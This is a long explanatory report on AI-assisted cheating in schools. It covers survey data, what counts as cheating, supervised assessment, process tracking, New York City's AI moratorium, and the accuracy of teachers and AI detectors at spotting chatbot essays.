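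Similarly, 62% of respondents in the Fordham study agreed that most students use AI on work they are meant to do without it, but only 26% admitted to using it on a test. Students at the colleges that Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon surveyed also reported much more misuse by their peers than by themselves. Students probably understate their own cheating and overstate other people's, so the true rate is likely to be between the two sets of figures. The belief that cheating is common matters even if it is exaggerated, because a student who thinks everyone else is cheating has a reason to cheat too.

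### The older evidence that cheating hadn't risen

The best-known evidence against a wave of AI cheating comes from Victor Lee and Denise Pope at Stanford University. Their anonymous surveys of high school students found that cheating rates were roughly unchanged after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Lee told the Stanford Graduate School of Education that the surveys ask about specific acts, such as copying material word for word in the past month, rather than asking students directly whether they cheat. Pope said that students are surprisingly honest in such surveys and, if anything, underreport cheating.

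Buck doubts that the result still holds, and he is probably right. The survey he discusses dates from spring 2023, and JR Mooren told him that most of the uptake of ChatGPT among Mooren's classmates came in the following school year. Small reports that 13% of teens used ChatGPT for schoolwork in 2023, while 54% used chatbots for it in Pew's 2025 survey. Pew's questions weren't identical, but Lee and Pope were measuring a time when most students hadn't started using chatbots for schoolwork. Challenge Success, the nonprofit whose surveys they drew on, wrote in 2026 about why students cheat but didn't update the count.

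The share of students who cheat may also be the wrong thing to measure. Buck cites surveys in which 95% of students admitted to cheating in some way during the previous year. If nearly everyone already cheats at something, AI can hardly raise that share, but it can change how much each student cheats. For example, a student who used to copy the occasional homework answer might now hand in whole essays written by AI. Teachers could therefore be right that cheating has become much worse, even if the share of students who cheat hasn't changed.

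### What counts as cheating

All of these estimates depend on what people count as cheating, and teachers and students disagree about that. Chris Mah, a doctoral student at Stanford, and Hillary Walker, who directs the Bay Area Writing Project, tested this in "Beyond Cheatbots," a study they described for CoSN, an association for school technology leaders. They showed 12 high school students and 16 writing teachers four ways a student might use ChatGPT for an essay against school uniforms: asking for two possible first sentences, asking for an outline, having it fix the errors in a paragraph, and having it argue the other side and supply counterarguments. The participants discussed these uses in pairs, then each ranked them by how much the student had learned and how much the student had cheated.

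Nearly half of the students, but none of the teachers, thought that the person who asked for counterarguments had cheated the most. The teachers disagreed with each other about the request for first sentences. About half ranked it as the worst cheating, and nearly half ranked it as involving the most learning. Some participants cared most about who had the ideas, and others about who wrote the words. They also compared ChatGPT with help that schools already accept, such as a teacher's suggestions or a grammar checker.

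The study had only 28 participants, too few to measure how common each opinion is. The ranking also made everyone name a worst case, even those who thought all four uses were fine. None of the four students asked ChatGPT to write the whole essay, a use people agree about much more. Lee said the vast majority of students in the Challenge Success survey thought that should never be allowed. People disagree about the middle ground, which includes a good deal of AI use.

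A cheating rate depends on which uses of AI the teacher counts as cheating. Suppose that in a class of 100, 10 students have a chatbot write their essays, 20 more get an outline from it, and 30 more ask it for counterarguments. The same class has a cheating rate of 10% if the teacher counts only the written essays, 30% if the teacher also counts outlines, and 60% if the teacher counts all three.

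RAND's respondents were just as divided about homework. Only 45% said that getting direct answers from AI was cheating, according to the California School Boards Association's summary, *Students express mixed feelings on AI use for homework*. Most did not consider it cheating to use AI to understand an assignment (80%) or to brainstorm (72%). A survey that only asks students whether they have cheated will miss those who copy answers without thinking of it as cheating. UC Berkeley News' *Study of AI use by undergrads revealing disparities in access* reported that 26% of surveyed undergraduates who used AI daily said they had used it to cheat, compared with 7% of monthly users. The same study found that students were often unsure what counted as cheating.

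This uncertainty produces some of the suspicion that worries the Harvard researchers. A college student quoted by WASK, a radio station, wondered whether she was cheating when ChatGPT summarized her reading or helped with an outline. Students often avoid asking their teachers, because admitting to any AI use could mark them as cheaters. A teacher who later learns that AI helped with the outline may wrongly conclude that the student was dishonest.

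Clear rules would help, and the enforcement side and the Harvard researchers could easily agree on that. Penalties without clear rules are riskier. Mah and Walker worried that alarm about cheating would worsen an existing pattern of schools punishing Black and brown boys more than others. City Journal notes that Black and Hispanic teens are more likely than white teens to use AI for schoolwork. If teachers decide for themselves what counts as cheating, those students have the most to lose from a mistake.

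### What a high cheating rate would change

Sometimes the evidence of cheating is overwhelming. Roberto Serrano, an economist at Brown University, gave his class a take-home midterm in spring 2026. The average score was 96, up from the 60s to 80s in earlier years, and nearly half the students got 100. On one problem, many used the same convoluted method that ChatGPT produced when Serrano gave it the problem. He told the Washington Post that he could see no explanation other than "massive cheating" (reprinted as Svrluga, 2026, *An Ivy League professor suspected AI cheating*).

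Serrano was surely right about the class as a whole. But suppose 45 of 100 students got a perfect score, and 5 of them would have done so honestly in any year. A professor who failed all 45 would fail 40 cheaters and 5 honest students, who would be the best economists in the room. The strange method is better evidence because it points to particular students, but it would miss those who cheated more carefully.

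The same is true of Mr. Reed. If a chatbot had written 50 of his 100 essays instead of 20, and the same proportions of each kind were polished, a polished essay would have a 75% chance of being the chatbot's. His suspicion would be right far more often, and he would suspect fewer honest students, since the number with polished essays would drop from 24 to 15.

That weakens the Harvard report's claim, which is most convincing when few students cheat. But the surveys don't show that most students hand in chatbot essays. In Fordham's survey, 29% of students had used AI to draft an essay at some point, so the share of AI-drafted essays in any one assignment is probably lower.

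However, more cheating makes things worse for each remaining honest student. Ana's teacher would be 75% sure that she had cheated, and he would have good reason to be. Stricter enforcement wouldn't help her without better evidence about who had cheated.

A teacher who knows that a class is using AI can also act on that without accusing individual students. Al Rabanera, who teaches math at a high school in Fullerton, California, tells each new class that he knows they are using AI. "I'm not going to pretend like you aren't," he says, according to The 74. He has stopped sending home problems that students can paste into a chatbot, so he has less need to work out who has done so.

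## The view that schools should change assessment or restrict AI

A third position is that schools should arrange work so that teachers don't have to guess who wrote it. Al Rabanera's answer to AI, which is to stop sending home problems that a chatbot can solve, is one example. Schools can also have teachers watch students work, record how students write a document, or keep AI away from students. Supporters don't need to settle how many students cheat or how much suspicion hurts, because a teacher who watched a student write an essay has no reason to suspect cheating.

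### Whether learning happened

Brett DeJager, who studies AI in schools at the University of Wisconsin–Stout, argues in *84% of students use AI for homework* (2026, republished by Fortune in July) that it matters whether there is evidence that students learned anything, not only whether they cheated with AI. He writes that finished homework was never perfect evidence of learning, since a parent might have helped too much or a friend might have supplied the answers, and that AI makes this problem much worse.

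DeJager advises teachers to decide what each assignment should measure and then collect evidence of that. If the goal is fluent writing, teachers may need to watch students write. If it is reading comprehension, students can explain or defend their reading of the text. For other assignments, teachers might have students criticize a chatbot's answer, or let them brainstorm with AI as long as they hand in their own notes.

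The survey behind the article ran from spring 2025 to spring 2026. It covered 303 educators and other school staff in Wisconsin and 132 in schools across the country.

| What respondents in DeJager's survey reported | Wisconsin | National |
|---|---|---|
| Worry about academic dishonesty and plagiarism | 65% | 74% |
| Worry about assessing learning when students use AI | 47% | 53% |
| Have noticed students relying more on AI | 29% | 40% |
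| Have noticed less critical thinking or problem-solving | 19% | 33% |
| Work in a district with a formal AI policy | 33% | 29% |

DeJager says the results are not nationally representative, and the respondents included IT staff and school counselors, who don't grade essays. The 74% is unrelated to the Harvard report's 74%.

The survey only partly supports the argument. About half the respondents worried about judging what students had learned, but more of them worried about dishonesty. DeJager, not the respondents, ranks the worry about learning as the deeper one.

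Authorship can still matter when teachers ask what students have learned. In a class that is learning to write, the teacher needs to know who wrote a paragraph. Who typed it may not matter much if the assignment is about the theme of a short story and the student can explain that theme.

### Supervised assessment

Many teachers have already moved writing into the classroom. Jessica Binney, who teaches Advanced Placement English in New York, used to assign three-to-five-page papers. Her students now write essays in class, by hand or on laptops with locked-down browsers, according to a summary by the blogger Jacobs. At a community college in Brooklyn, Matthew Gartner has first-year students write on paper for 30 minutes and then share their drafts in small groups.

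Oral exams, which are older than written ones, are also coming back. The Straits Times' *AI is accelerating a tech backlash in American classrooms* (2025) describes a Harvard professor who, in 1857, made a bonfire of the new exam booklets meant to replace oral recitation. A less drastic option is to keep the take-home essay and add a short interview in which the student explains why she chose her evidence or answers an objection.

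Australia's higher education regulator, the Tertiary Education Quality and Standards Agency, has endorsed a version of this view. In its latest commissioned advice on the subject, *Enacting assessment reform in a time of artificial intelligence*, Lodge, Bearman and colleagues (2025) write that detecting AI use with certainty is "all but impossible." They want universities to redesign assessment rather than rely mainly on detection. They say that for any given task, a university can allow AI within limits, design the task so that AI makes no difference to what it measures, or supervise students directly. They warn that allowing any AI use usually means allowing it for the whole task, which is awkward for a teacher who wants to permit only brainstorming.

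The advice is not binding and concerns adults at university, but schools could borrow its idea that only some work has to be secure. A university can require students to pass at least one supervised task in every subject. This is quick to introduce, but somebody has to schedule and supervise dozens of separate tasks. Alternatively, the university can place fewer supervised tasks at important points across a whole degree, which may save work eventually but takes a lot of coordination first.

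A high school English department might supervise two essays a term and count everything else as practice. A student who gave the practice essays to a chatbot would still lose the practice, so this doesn't prevent the lost learning that worries Daniel Buck, but it gives teachers less reason to investigate.

England's regulator, the Office for Students, also wants assessments that reliably measure what students know, and universities that fall short could face sanctions, according to EconoTimes' *England Regulator Urges Universities to Make AI-Era Grades Reliable* (2026). *Making AI work for students* (Fleming and Harrison-Graves, 2026) describes research by the regulator and the charity Advance HE with nearly 100 students and more than 200 staff. Many courses had made their high-stakes assessments robust, but students could still use AI to complete others without showing the knowledge those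 assessments were meant to test. Students were frustrated that universities seemed unable to tell human work from AI work. This is some evidence that honest students want better assessment and don't just tolerate it.

There is also decent evidence that supervision helps teachers assess students more accurately. In the ALEKS math study, the signs of AI use disappeared under supervision. But the researchers didn't examine whether supervision improved relations between students and teachers.

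#### The teacher's time

Supervised essays take up lesson time, and interviews take up even more. A teacher who interviews 120 students for ten minutes each needs 20 hours for a single assignment. That is 24 lessons of 50 minutes, or nearly a full week of teaching for someone who teaches five lessons a day. The teacher also needs time to read the essays and has to give the other students something to do during the interviews.

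Few teachers could do this more than once or twice a year. Interviewing one student in five, picked at random, would take less time, at four hours per assignment. Over four assignments, each student would have a 59% chance of at least one interview (1 minus 0.8 to the fourth power), so having a chatbot write every essay would be risky. Random selection also avoids singling students out. When Mr. Reed asked Ana whether she'd had any help, she knew he was asking because her essay was good. If he had picked her at random, she could not have inferred from the same conversation whether he suspected her.

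#### Students with disabilities

Handwriting is slow or painful for some students, and a timed essay is hard for many others. A student who gets time and a half needs about 68 minutes for a 45-minute essay, which is longer than most lessons. Oral exams help some of these students but are worse for a student who stammers or is still learning English.

Schools that restrict AI can make exceptions, and often must by law. Ailish Brady, an education adviser to New York's mayor, gave the example of students with severe cerebral palsy who write whole papers with software that tracks their eye movements. Exceptions are harder to decide for students whose need is less obvious or who have no formal diagnosis. Fleming and Harrison-Graves found that AI tools help some disabled students, and some whose first language isn't English, to access the material. A classroom without AI removes that help unless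 the student asks for an exception, which may mean telling classmates or a teacher about a disability.

#### What happens to long essays

Marc Watkins, who directs an AI institute for teachers at the University of Mississippi, says the research essay students wrote in their own time is "unfortunately, gone", according to Jacobs. This is a loss because, in 40 minutes, a student can't read three sources that disagree, change her mind, or throw away a bad draft and start again. Lodge and colleagues also warn universities that relying too much on exams can limit the assessment of complex abilities.

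In-class writing can also mislead a teacher who uses it to judge work done at home. Ana spent a whole weekend on her best essay, which was about a play she liked. Her in-class essay will be shorter and rougher, as nearly everyone's is. If Mr. Reed judges her ability by it, the gap between the two will make her honest weekend essay look more suspicious.

A reasonable compromise is to keep one long essay and supervise parts of it. Students could plan it in class, write it at home, and then answer a few questions about it or revise a paragraph in front of the teacher. That would preserve most of the value of long writing, but it would take up some lesson time, and a determined student could still have a chatbot write the draft at home.

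### Process tracking

Software can replace some of a teacher's supervision of student writing. Turnitin, best known for its plagiarism checker, sells a tool called Clarity in which students write in an online editor. The teacher can replay the draft, see which passages the student pasted in and how long the work took, and read the student's exchanges with a built-in AI assistant if the teacher has turned it on. The version history in an ordinary online document provides a rougher record of the same process.

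A draft a student wrote honestly usually has false starts, deletions and long pauses, while an essay copied from a chatbot may appear in one block. In October, Ana could have used a record like this to show Mr. Reed a weekend's worth of drafting and settle his doubts.

The record is weaker evidence than it looks, however. A student can read a chatbot's essay off a phone and type it in. Tiku reports in *These teachers fight AI cheating* that companies also sell "humanizers" that claim to fool tracking apps by slowly typing AI text into a document. Honest students can produce odd records too, for example by drafting on paper or pasting in paragraphs from another program. At three minutes each, 120 replays take six hours, so most teachers would probably again rely on a hunch to decide which ones to open.

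The available figures come from Turnitin. *Teachers Forge Ahead on Integrating AI* (Finkel, 2026) covers the company's report for the second quarter of 2026, which drew partly on how students use its Clarity tool. Students were most likely to ask for AI feedback while drafting (43%), followed by proofreading (18%), getting started (11%) and researching (6%). Of those who wanted help with drafting, 72% asked things like whether the paper matched the rubric. This suggests that many students use AI much as they would use a patient teacher. But these students knew or could have known that Clarity was recording them, and a student who wants a finished essay has no reason to ask for it there. Turnitin also reported that educators want AI products to show how students are using them, which Clarity does.

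None of these numbers measure how students feel about the recording. Whether it feels like support or surveillance probably depends on who controls the record and what consequences it can have. A student who keeps her own drafting history can show it to a teacher who doubts her, but one who has to write every assignment in a monitored editor may worry about each pause and each pasted sentence. Writers also need to write badly at first, which is harder when somebody is watching.

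Tim Needles, a technology specialist for a New York school district, told Finkel he wondered whether the best students are the most afraid to use AI because it might look like cheating. If he is right, a log of their chatbot questions will frighten them more unless the teacher has already said which questions are fine. Brookings tells parents that a new demand for drafts or explanations may mean both that a teacher wants to understand what students know and that the school is worried about academic integrity, and students can presumably interpret it both ways too.

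### New York City's moratorium

New York City is keeping AI away from most of its students for one year. Mayor Zohran Mamdani and the schools chancellor, Kamar Samuels, announced the moratorium on September 2, 2026. It applies to nearly 600,000 students, two thirds of the city's enrollment, including two-year-olds in the 2-K program, according to *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026). The table below gives the main terms from that announcement and from New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*.

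| Group | Rule for 2026–27 |
|---|---|
| Students from 2-K through eighth grade | No software with generative AI that students use themselves |
| High school students | Two required 45-minute lessons on AI; AI tools only in five pilot programs or career courses, under a teacher's supervision |
| Students with disabilities and English learners | Continued access to the tools they need, including any technology in a student's formal support plan |
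| Teachers | AI allowed for planning and operational tasks, but not for grading, monitoring behavior or making decisions about students |

The pilots can include at most 50,000 students, about one in six high schoolers, and at most five classes per school. City officials also said they would drop more than 38 previously allowed programs or disable the AI in them, including an AI reading tutor called Amira. Companion chatbots, which offer emotional support, are banned in every grade.

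Mamdani and Samuels said that young children learn from people and from struggling with hard problems, and that technology companies want profits and data. Mamdani said he had yet to see a study showing that AI benefits elementary and middle school students, apart from research sponsored by companies that stand to profit. Taitt reported in *No AI until high school* that parents' groups had pushed for a moratorium and that more than half of the City Council had signed a letter asking the city to halt the expansion of AI in classrooms.

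Cheating was not among the main reasons, but a reporter raised it, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's transcript, *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference To Make Education Announcement With Chancellor Samuels* (2026). The reporter said students were using AI at home to write for them and asked whether the city could give teachers any tools to spot it. Samuels replied that the city would keep supporting teachers in combating home use and that conversations with parents mattered. He pointed to the ban on cellphones in schools, which he said had led to strong conversations about managing students at home. He didn't name a tool or offer evidence that a ban at school would reduce students' AI use at home.

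Earlier bans don't supply that evidence either. New York blocked ChatGPT on school networks soon after its release in late 2022 and later reversed course, according to Klein (2026), in *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?*. Los Angeles has now announced a moratorium on AI use by all students on devices the district owns. Blocks like these don't cover a student's own phone at home. A school ban might still reduce home use by persuading parents to set similar rules, or it might just move all of the use to homework, where teachers can't see it. A group of students, teachers, parents and experts will send the city recommendations in April 2027. They could find out which effect a ban has by asking students about AI use at home, ideally alongside students in a similar city without a ban.

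Some critics think the policy is too strict. Jean-Claude Brizard, who runs Digital Promise, a technology and equity nonprofit, told Klein that better-off children will learn to use AI anyway and that poor children will suffer. Casap argues in *Will Kids Pay the Price for AI Panic?* that blanket bans could deprive children of help with early reading, and defends New Mexico's use of Amira.

Others think it is too weak. The AI Moratorium Coalition, which had wanted a two-year moratorium, called the high school pilots "dangerous" because they lacked clear evaluations or a way to opt in or out, according to K-12 Dive. Kelly Clancy, a parent who leads another group, told Klein that families and schools could easily ignore the city's recommended limits on screen time.

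Brizard's objection is serious if AI skills take years to learn, but a one-year pause for young children is unlikely to leave many of them far behind. The decision to switch off Amira, an AI tutor that listens to children read aloud, seems harder to defend. Nobody suspects a child of cheating when she reads aloud to a tutor, so switching it off does nothing for trust in written work, though there may be other reasons to do so.

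Most of the moratorium has little to do with suspicion. It covers only grades below high school, while the Harvard researchers interviewed young people aged 15 to 19. It also restricts AI in classrooms, where teachers can already see what students are doing, whereas suspicion arises over work they do elsewhere. The rule most relevant to the Harvard report bars New York teachers from grading with AI, which students suspect them of doing. The city issued that rule in March, before it decided on the moratorium.

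### Avoiding suspicion or restoring trust

The Harvard researchers doubt that changing assessment or restricting AI is enough. Tench and colleagues say the most important skills for teachers now are relational rather than technical, such as asking good questions and helping a student reflect on a choice. They want teachers to move "from assuming to asking," which Tench told Ofgang means asking students what they use AI for instead of assuming they use it for everything. Lydia Bach, the high school senior, told ABC News that she trusts teachers who discuss things openly more than those who shut students down.

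On this view, supervised writing avoids the need for trust. Trusting a student partly means believing her when you can't check. If Mr. Reed watches Ana write every essay, he never has to believe her, and she never learns whether he would. When she next hands in something written at home, such as a college application essay, they could be in the same position as in October. An adjunct professor quoted by Salon (2025) hated "teaching from a defensive place," and a teacher can feel just as defensive while supervising a handwritten exam.

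But trust also grows from good evidence. If Mr. Reed sees Ana argue well on paper under supervision every other week, he has better grounds for believing she wrote her weekend essay herself, provided he allows for the extra time she had at home. He also regains some of his sense of how she writes. Supervision doesn't have to feel like an accusation. Students have sat supervised exams for generations, and few conclude that the teacher suspects them personally, because everyone is treated the same.

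According to Briefly's *AI was eroding trust in my classroom*, a history professor at New York University had already banned laptops from class when AI made online papers a source of distrust. The professor then bought every student a $1 notebook for handwritten journals on the reading. In anonymous comments, several students wrote that they had disliked the idea of a class without laptops but ended up glad of it because the class was more engaging. They didn't say they trusted the professor more or felt more trusted, and without a comparison class, it is unclear whether the notebooks or good teaching made the class more engaging.

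The two remedies can also overlap. A ten-minute interview about an essay gets a teacher and a student talking about the student's ideas, which is a large part of what the Harvard researchers want. The conversation is strained if the student thinks her grade depends on proving her innocence, but much better if every student is interviewed and the teacher is curious about the answers.

Changing assessment probably removes doubt about a particular essay better than talking does, since a teacher who saw the work being done doesn't need the student to be frank about it. But it does much less to get students to ask teachers the questions they now take to chatbots. Ana could write every essay by hand in front of Mr. Reed and still ask a chatbot about thesis statements at home, because she is embarrassed to ask him.

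## Whether teachers or software can tell who used AI

The Harvard report assumes that a teacher who doubts an essay can rarely find out who wrote it. Supporters of enforcement must assume the opposite, because penalties are fair only if teachers can usually tell. Experiments mostly support the report about teachers' own judgment, which tends to be poor. The best AI detectors are much more accurate, and can now identify essays written entirely by a chatbot while rarely flagging honest writers. Teachers' judgment and detectors are both less helpful when a chatbot has improved a student's own draft, and people also disagree most about whether this counts as cheating.

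### What teachers can tell from reading

Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues (2024), in *Do teachers spot AI?*, ran two experiments with short argumentative essays in English, written either by eleventh graders in Germany and Switzerland or by ChatGPT. In the first experiment, 89 trainee teachers at a German university each read four essays, knowing that half came from AI. They caught 45% of the ChatGPT essays and wrongly suspected 46% of the students' essays, which is no better than chance.

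The second experiment used 200 experienced teachers, mostly from Britain and North America, who knew only that some of the essays came from AI. They caught 38% of the ChatGPT essays and wrongly suspected 27% of the students' essays. That is slightly better than guessing, since a teacher who suspected a third of all essays at random would catch about a third of the ChatGPT essays.

These teachers were much more likely to suspect AI use in good essays than in weak ones. They wrongly suspected 37% of the good student essays but only 17% of the weak ones, and they caught 65% of the good ChatGPT essays but just 11% of those that the researchers had told ChatGPT to write at a low level. This is the best experimental support for the Harvard interviewees who held back their best work, because writing badly would have more than halved an honest student's risk of suspicion. The student writers were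 all learning English as a foreign language, though, so the gap might be different for native speakers.

The experienced teachers were no more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. On average, they put their chance of being right at about 80%. The report uses "AI-dar" to mean a teacher's perceived ability to detect AI use, so strong AI-dar may reflect only confidence.

The study used the 2023 version of ChatGPT, and teachers have had years of practice since. Some newer results are a little better. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review of research on whether people can recognize AI content, includes a 2025 study in which 63 university lecturers correctly identified 57% of AI texts and 64% of human ones. In *Can educators distinguish between medical student and generative AI‐authored reflections?*, 28 medical educators correctly identified the author of 2.7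 out of 4 pieces on average, while guessing would have averaged 2.

*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) tested five admissions officers at an American master's program in public policy. Each officer rated up to 100 application essays, half of them probably AI-written, on a scale from "very likely human" to "very likely AI". Given one essay of each kind, an officer would rate the AI essay as more likely to be AI-written about 70% of the time. The researchers didn't know for certain who had written the essays and used GPTZero, a commercial detector, to classify them, so the true figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

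The officers also gave lower marks to essays they suspected, and this held when the researchers controlled for each essay's quality and whether GPTZero had classed it as AI. An honest applicant who writes like a chatbot may therefore lose marks without being accused, and so without a chance to respond. This fits the Harvard report's claim that suspicion itself does harm. The experienced teachers in the Fleckenstein study didn't mark down the essays they suspected, but they weren't enforcing a rule, whereas the master's program had banned AI.

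#### People who use AI a lot

Some people are very good at recognizing AI-written text. For *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust* (2025), Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer paid freelancers to read nonfiction articles and say which ones came from AI. Four readers who never used chatbots, or never used them for writing, did about as well as chance on a batch of 60 articles. One reader who edited AI text every day got nearly all of them right. The researchers then recruited four more people with similar experience, who did almost as well.

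The inexperienced readers mistook fancy words and a neutral tone for signs of AI, so they suspected many human writers. They also took correct grammar as a sign of a human writer, though people make more grammatical errors than chatbots do. The frequent users recognized the words and stock sentence structures that chatbots overuse. This is encouraging for enforcement because it suggests that teachers would get better at spotting AI writing if they worked with chatbots more.

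Even so, one of the five frequent users caught only 5 of the 30 articles written by OpenAI's o1-pro, a model that was new at the time. A majority vote of the five was wrong about only 1 article in 300. A school can't have five people read every essay, but it could ask several to read a disputed one. However, the human articles came from professional publications such as the *New York Times*, so the same readers might not do as well with tenth graders' essays.

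| Readers | AI text identified | Human text wrongly suspected | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 trainee teachers | 45% | 46% | Fleckenstein and colleagues |
| 200 experienced teachers | 38% | 27% | Fleckenstein and colleagues |
| 63 university lecturers | 57% | 36% | *Is it Cake or is it AI?* |
| 4 people who didn't write with AI | 57% | about 52% | Russell and colleagues |
| 5 people who often wrote with AI | 93% | about 4% | Russell and colleagues |

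Classroom teachers have one advantage over most of these readers because they know the student, but that knowledge misled Mr. Reed about Ana's *Macbeth* essay.

### How AI detectors work

An AI detector gives a text a score and labels it AI-written if the score passes a cut-off. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, describes how three commercial detectors do this.

GPTZero measures how predictable the words in a text are, using a measure researchers call perplexity. A chatbot builds a sentence by repeatedly picking a likely next word, so its prose tends to contain few surprises. For example, after "the experiment was a complete," the words "success" and "failure" are likely, and "window" is not. People tend to mix predictable sentences with odd ones, and GPTZero also measures that variation, which it calls burstiness.

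The developers of Pangram and Originality.ai trained software on large collections of human and AI writing until it could tell the two apart. Pangram's developers say they also use "hard-negative mining," which means finding human texts that the software mistakes for AI writing and retraining it on them.

None of this gives teachers the kind of proof they get from a plagiarism checker, which can show them the web page a student copied from. An AI detector has no original to show, and its percentages are easy to misread. Depending on the product, "76% AI" may be an estimated probability or the share of the text that the software attributes to AI, and neither is the chance that a student broke a rule.

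A detector can wrongly label a student's own work as AI-written (a false positive) or AI writing as human (a miss). Raising the cut-off reduces false positives but increases misses. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, suggest that institutions first decide how many false positives they can tolerate, for example 1 in 200, and then set the cut-off to match. For education they advise a strict limit on false positives, even though more AI writing would go undetected.

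### How often detectors are wrong

Jabarian and Imas tested the same three commercial detectors, and an older open-source one called RoBERTa, on 1,992 human passages from before 2020 and on matching passages written by four AI models. The human passages included news articles, blogs, reviews, résumés and extracts from novels. Some of the results use the best possible cut-off for each detector, which the researchers could find only because they knew who had written each passage. A school doesn't know that, so the table below uses their results for a fixed cut-off of 0.5.

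Epoch AI ran a newer test on the detector versions available in June 2026. It used 495 human passages from before 2022, by 99 published authors, and AI passages from three more recent models. The models wrote some passages from a simple prompt and others in imitation of a particular author.

| Detector | False positives, 2025 test | Misses, 2025 test (depending on AI model) | False positives, 2026 test | Misses, 2026 test, simple prompt | Misses, 2026 test, imitated style |
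|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 1–3% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3–3% | 0% | 1% | 11% |
| Originality.ai | 0.1% | 3–37% | 4% | 0.3% | 18% |
| RoBERTa | 95% | 1–2% | not tested | not tested | not tested |

Judging by these results, the best commercial detectors now work well on text that a chatbot wrote from start to finish. But accuracy depends heavily on which detector a school uses. RoBERTa labeled nearly everything AI-written, including 95% of the human passages, so a teacher who relied on it would accuse almost the whole class. Tools that rewrite AI text to sound more human also lower detectors' accuracy.

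Neither test included Turnitin, whose detector comes up in one of the court cases below. According to Bloomberg's *Do AI Detectors Work?*, the company declined to let reporters test its detector but said that it wrongly flags about 4% of individual sentences. That figure can't be compared with the ones in the table, which are for whole passages.

A false positive rate of 0% in a test also doesn't mean a detector never makes mistakes. A detector that wrongly flagged 1 human-written passage in 200 would still have about an 8% chance of making no errors on 495 of them. At that rate, a high school with 1,000 students who each hand in 40 pieces of their own writing a year would get about 200 false positives a year.

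Short answers are harder to judge than essays. In the 2025 test, GPTZero wrongly flagged about 3% of human-written product reviews of fewer than 50 words as AI-generated, roughly four times its overall false positive rate. Teachers should be especially wary of running a detector on a paragraph of homework.

#### Old writing and new students

Both tests used human writing from before ChatGPT because no chatbot could have written it. But students now read a lot of AI text, and some may have started to write like it. If so, tests on older writing will underestimate how often detectors mistake students' own work for AI.

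*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reports that a detector attributed 6.6% of the text to AI even in the group of students who were not given access to it. The researchers think this was probably a mixture of students secretly using AI, false positives, and students whose natural style resembles a chatbot's. They couldn't tell how much each contributed, and a teacher can't tell which one explains a single flagged essay.

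#### Essays that are partly AI

Most tests treat a text as written by either a person or a chatbot, but many students' work is written by both. GPTZero's "AI written" category, for example, includes human writing that AI has rewritten. A student who drafts an essay alone and then has a chatbot polish every sentence could get the same verdict as a student who wrote nothing. Whether the first student cheated depends on the teacher's rules, which the software doesn't have.

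People struggle with mixed writing too. In *Ability of AI detection tools and humans to accurately identify different forms*, human raters could label a text as mixed. Even so, they labeled only 5 of 30 unaided human texts as human, calling 12 mixed and 13 AI. They correctly identified 23% of the AI texts with light editing and 30% of those with heavy editing. The samples are small.

### Whose writing gets flagged by mistake

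The most famous criticism of detectors is that they are unfair to non-native English speakers. Liang and colleagues found in 2023 that the detectors of the time flagged more than half of a set of their essays, a result Bloomberg also cites. A likely reason is that people writing in a second language often use common words and simple sentences, which are easy to predict. Bloomberg adds that OpenAI held back a detection tool partly because it might harm such students.

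Newer detectors may have largely fixed this bias against non-native English writers. Isley and colleagues ran GPTZero on nearly 7,500 master's applications, about half of them from the three admissions cycles before applicants could have made much use of ChatGPT. GPTZero flagged virtually none of the essays from those three cycles, and the researchers found no sign that false positives were more common among international applicants or people who had taken an English test. Their conclusion rests on one program, and GPTZero gave them free access. Master's applicants also have strong reasons to polish their English, so the result may not apply to a high school student who started learning it two years ago.

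A detector's error rate can also vary with the type of writing. In Epoch AI's test, Originality.ai wrongly flagged 10% of the human-written fiction as AI, but only about 1% of the blog posts and scientific writing. A creative writing teacher who used it would therefore get more false flags than the overall rate of 4% suggests.

Teachers also wrongly suspect some groups of students more than others, and the gap is probably larger than with detectors. The experienced teachers in the Fleckenstein study suspected good student writers about twice as often as weak ones. A school that bans detectors to protect students from unfair accusations may end up relying on teachers' hunches, which were usually worse than detectors in these experiments.

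### What the error rates mean for a class

Suppose a teacher has 120 essays, of which a chatbot wrote 30 and students wrote 90. Going by hunches, the teacher correctly suspects 70% of the chatbot essays and wrongly suspects 20% of the honest ones, which is a good deal better than the teachers in the Fleckenstein study did. A detector flags 90% of the chatbot essays and 2% of the honest ones. The last row of the table applies the results of the 200 experienced teachers to the same essays.

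| Method | Chatbot essays caught, out of 30 | Honest essays wrongly suspected, out of 90 | Share of suspicions that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical hunch | 21 | 18 | 54% |
| Hypothetical detector | 27 | about 2 | 94% |
| Experienced teachers' actual accuracy | about 11 | about 24 | 32% |

A teacher who acted only on hunches would be wrong about nearly half of the students involved. At the accuracy experienced teachers showed, two out of three students they suspected would be honest. These error rates are a good reason for teachers to ask students before assuming they used AI, as the Harvard researchers want.

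The detector does far better than Mr. Reed, but the share of correct flags depends on how many students cheat in both cases. If a chatbot had written only 6 of the 120 essays, the detector would catch about 5 of them and flag about 2 that students wrote themselves, so only 70% of its flags would be correct.

Combining the teacher's hunch with the detector's result helps. If the teacher acted only on essays that both she and the detector flagged, and their errors were unrelated, she would catch about 19 of the 30 chatbot essays and wrongly suspect an honest student only about once in every three assignments. In practice their errors are probably related, because a detector may well flag the same prose that sounds like a chatbot to a teacher. A teacher who already knows the detector's result will also find it hard to form an independent opinion.

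#### One student over a year

Small error rates also add up for each student. Suppose an honest student hands in 40 pieces of work in a year, and a detector with a 2% false positive rate checks them all. The chance that it clears every piece is 0.98 to the 40th power, or about 45%, so she has about a 55% chance of at least one false flag. That chance falls to 18% with a false positive rate of 0.5%, and to 4% with a rate of 0.1%. This is a good reason for schools to pay for a better detector or check fewer assignments.

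This calculation assumes that errors are independent, so a false flag on one essay doesn't make a false flag on the student's next essay more likely. That is probably not quite true, since a student's style carries over from one essay to another. In a school where 1,000 honest students each hand in 40 pieces a year, a 2% false-flag rate produces 800 false flags. If the errors were independent, about 554 students would receive at least one. At the other extreme, the detector might flag everything by the same 20 students and nothing by anyone else.

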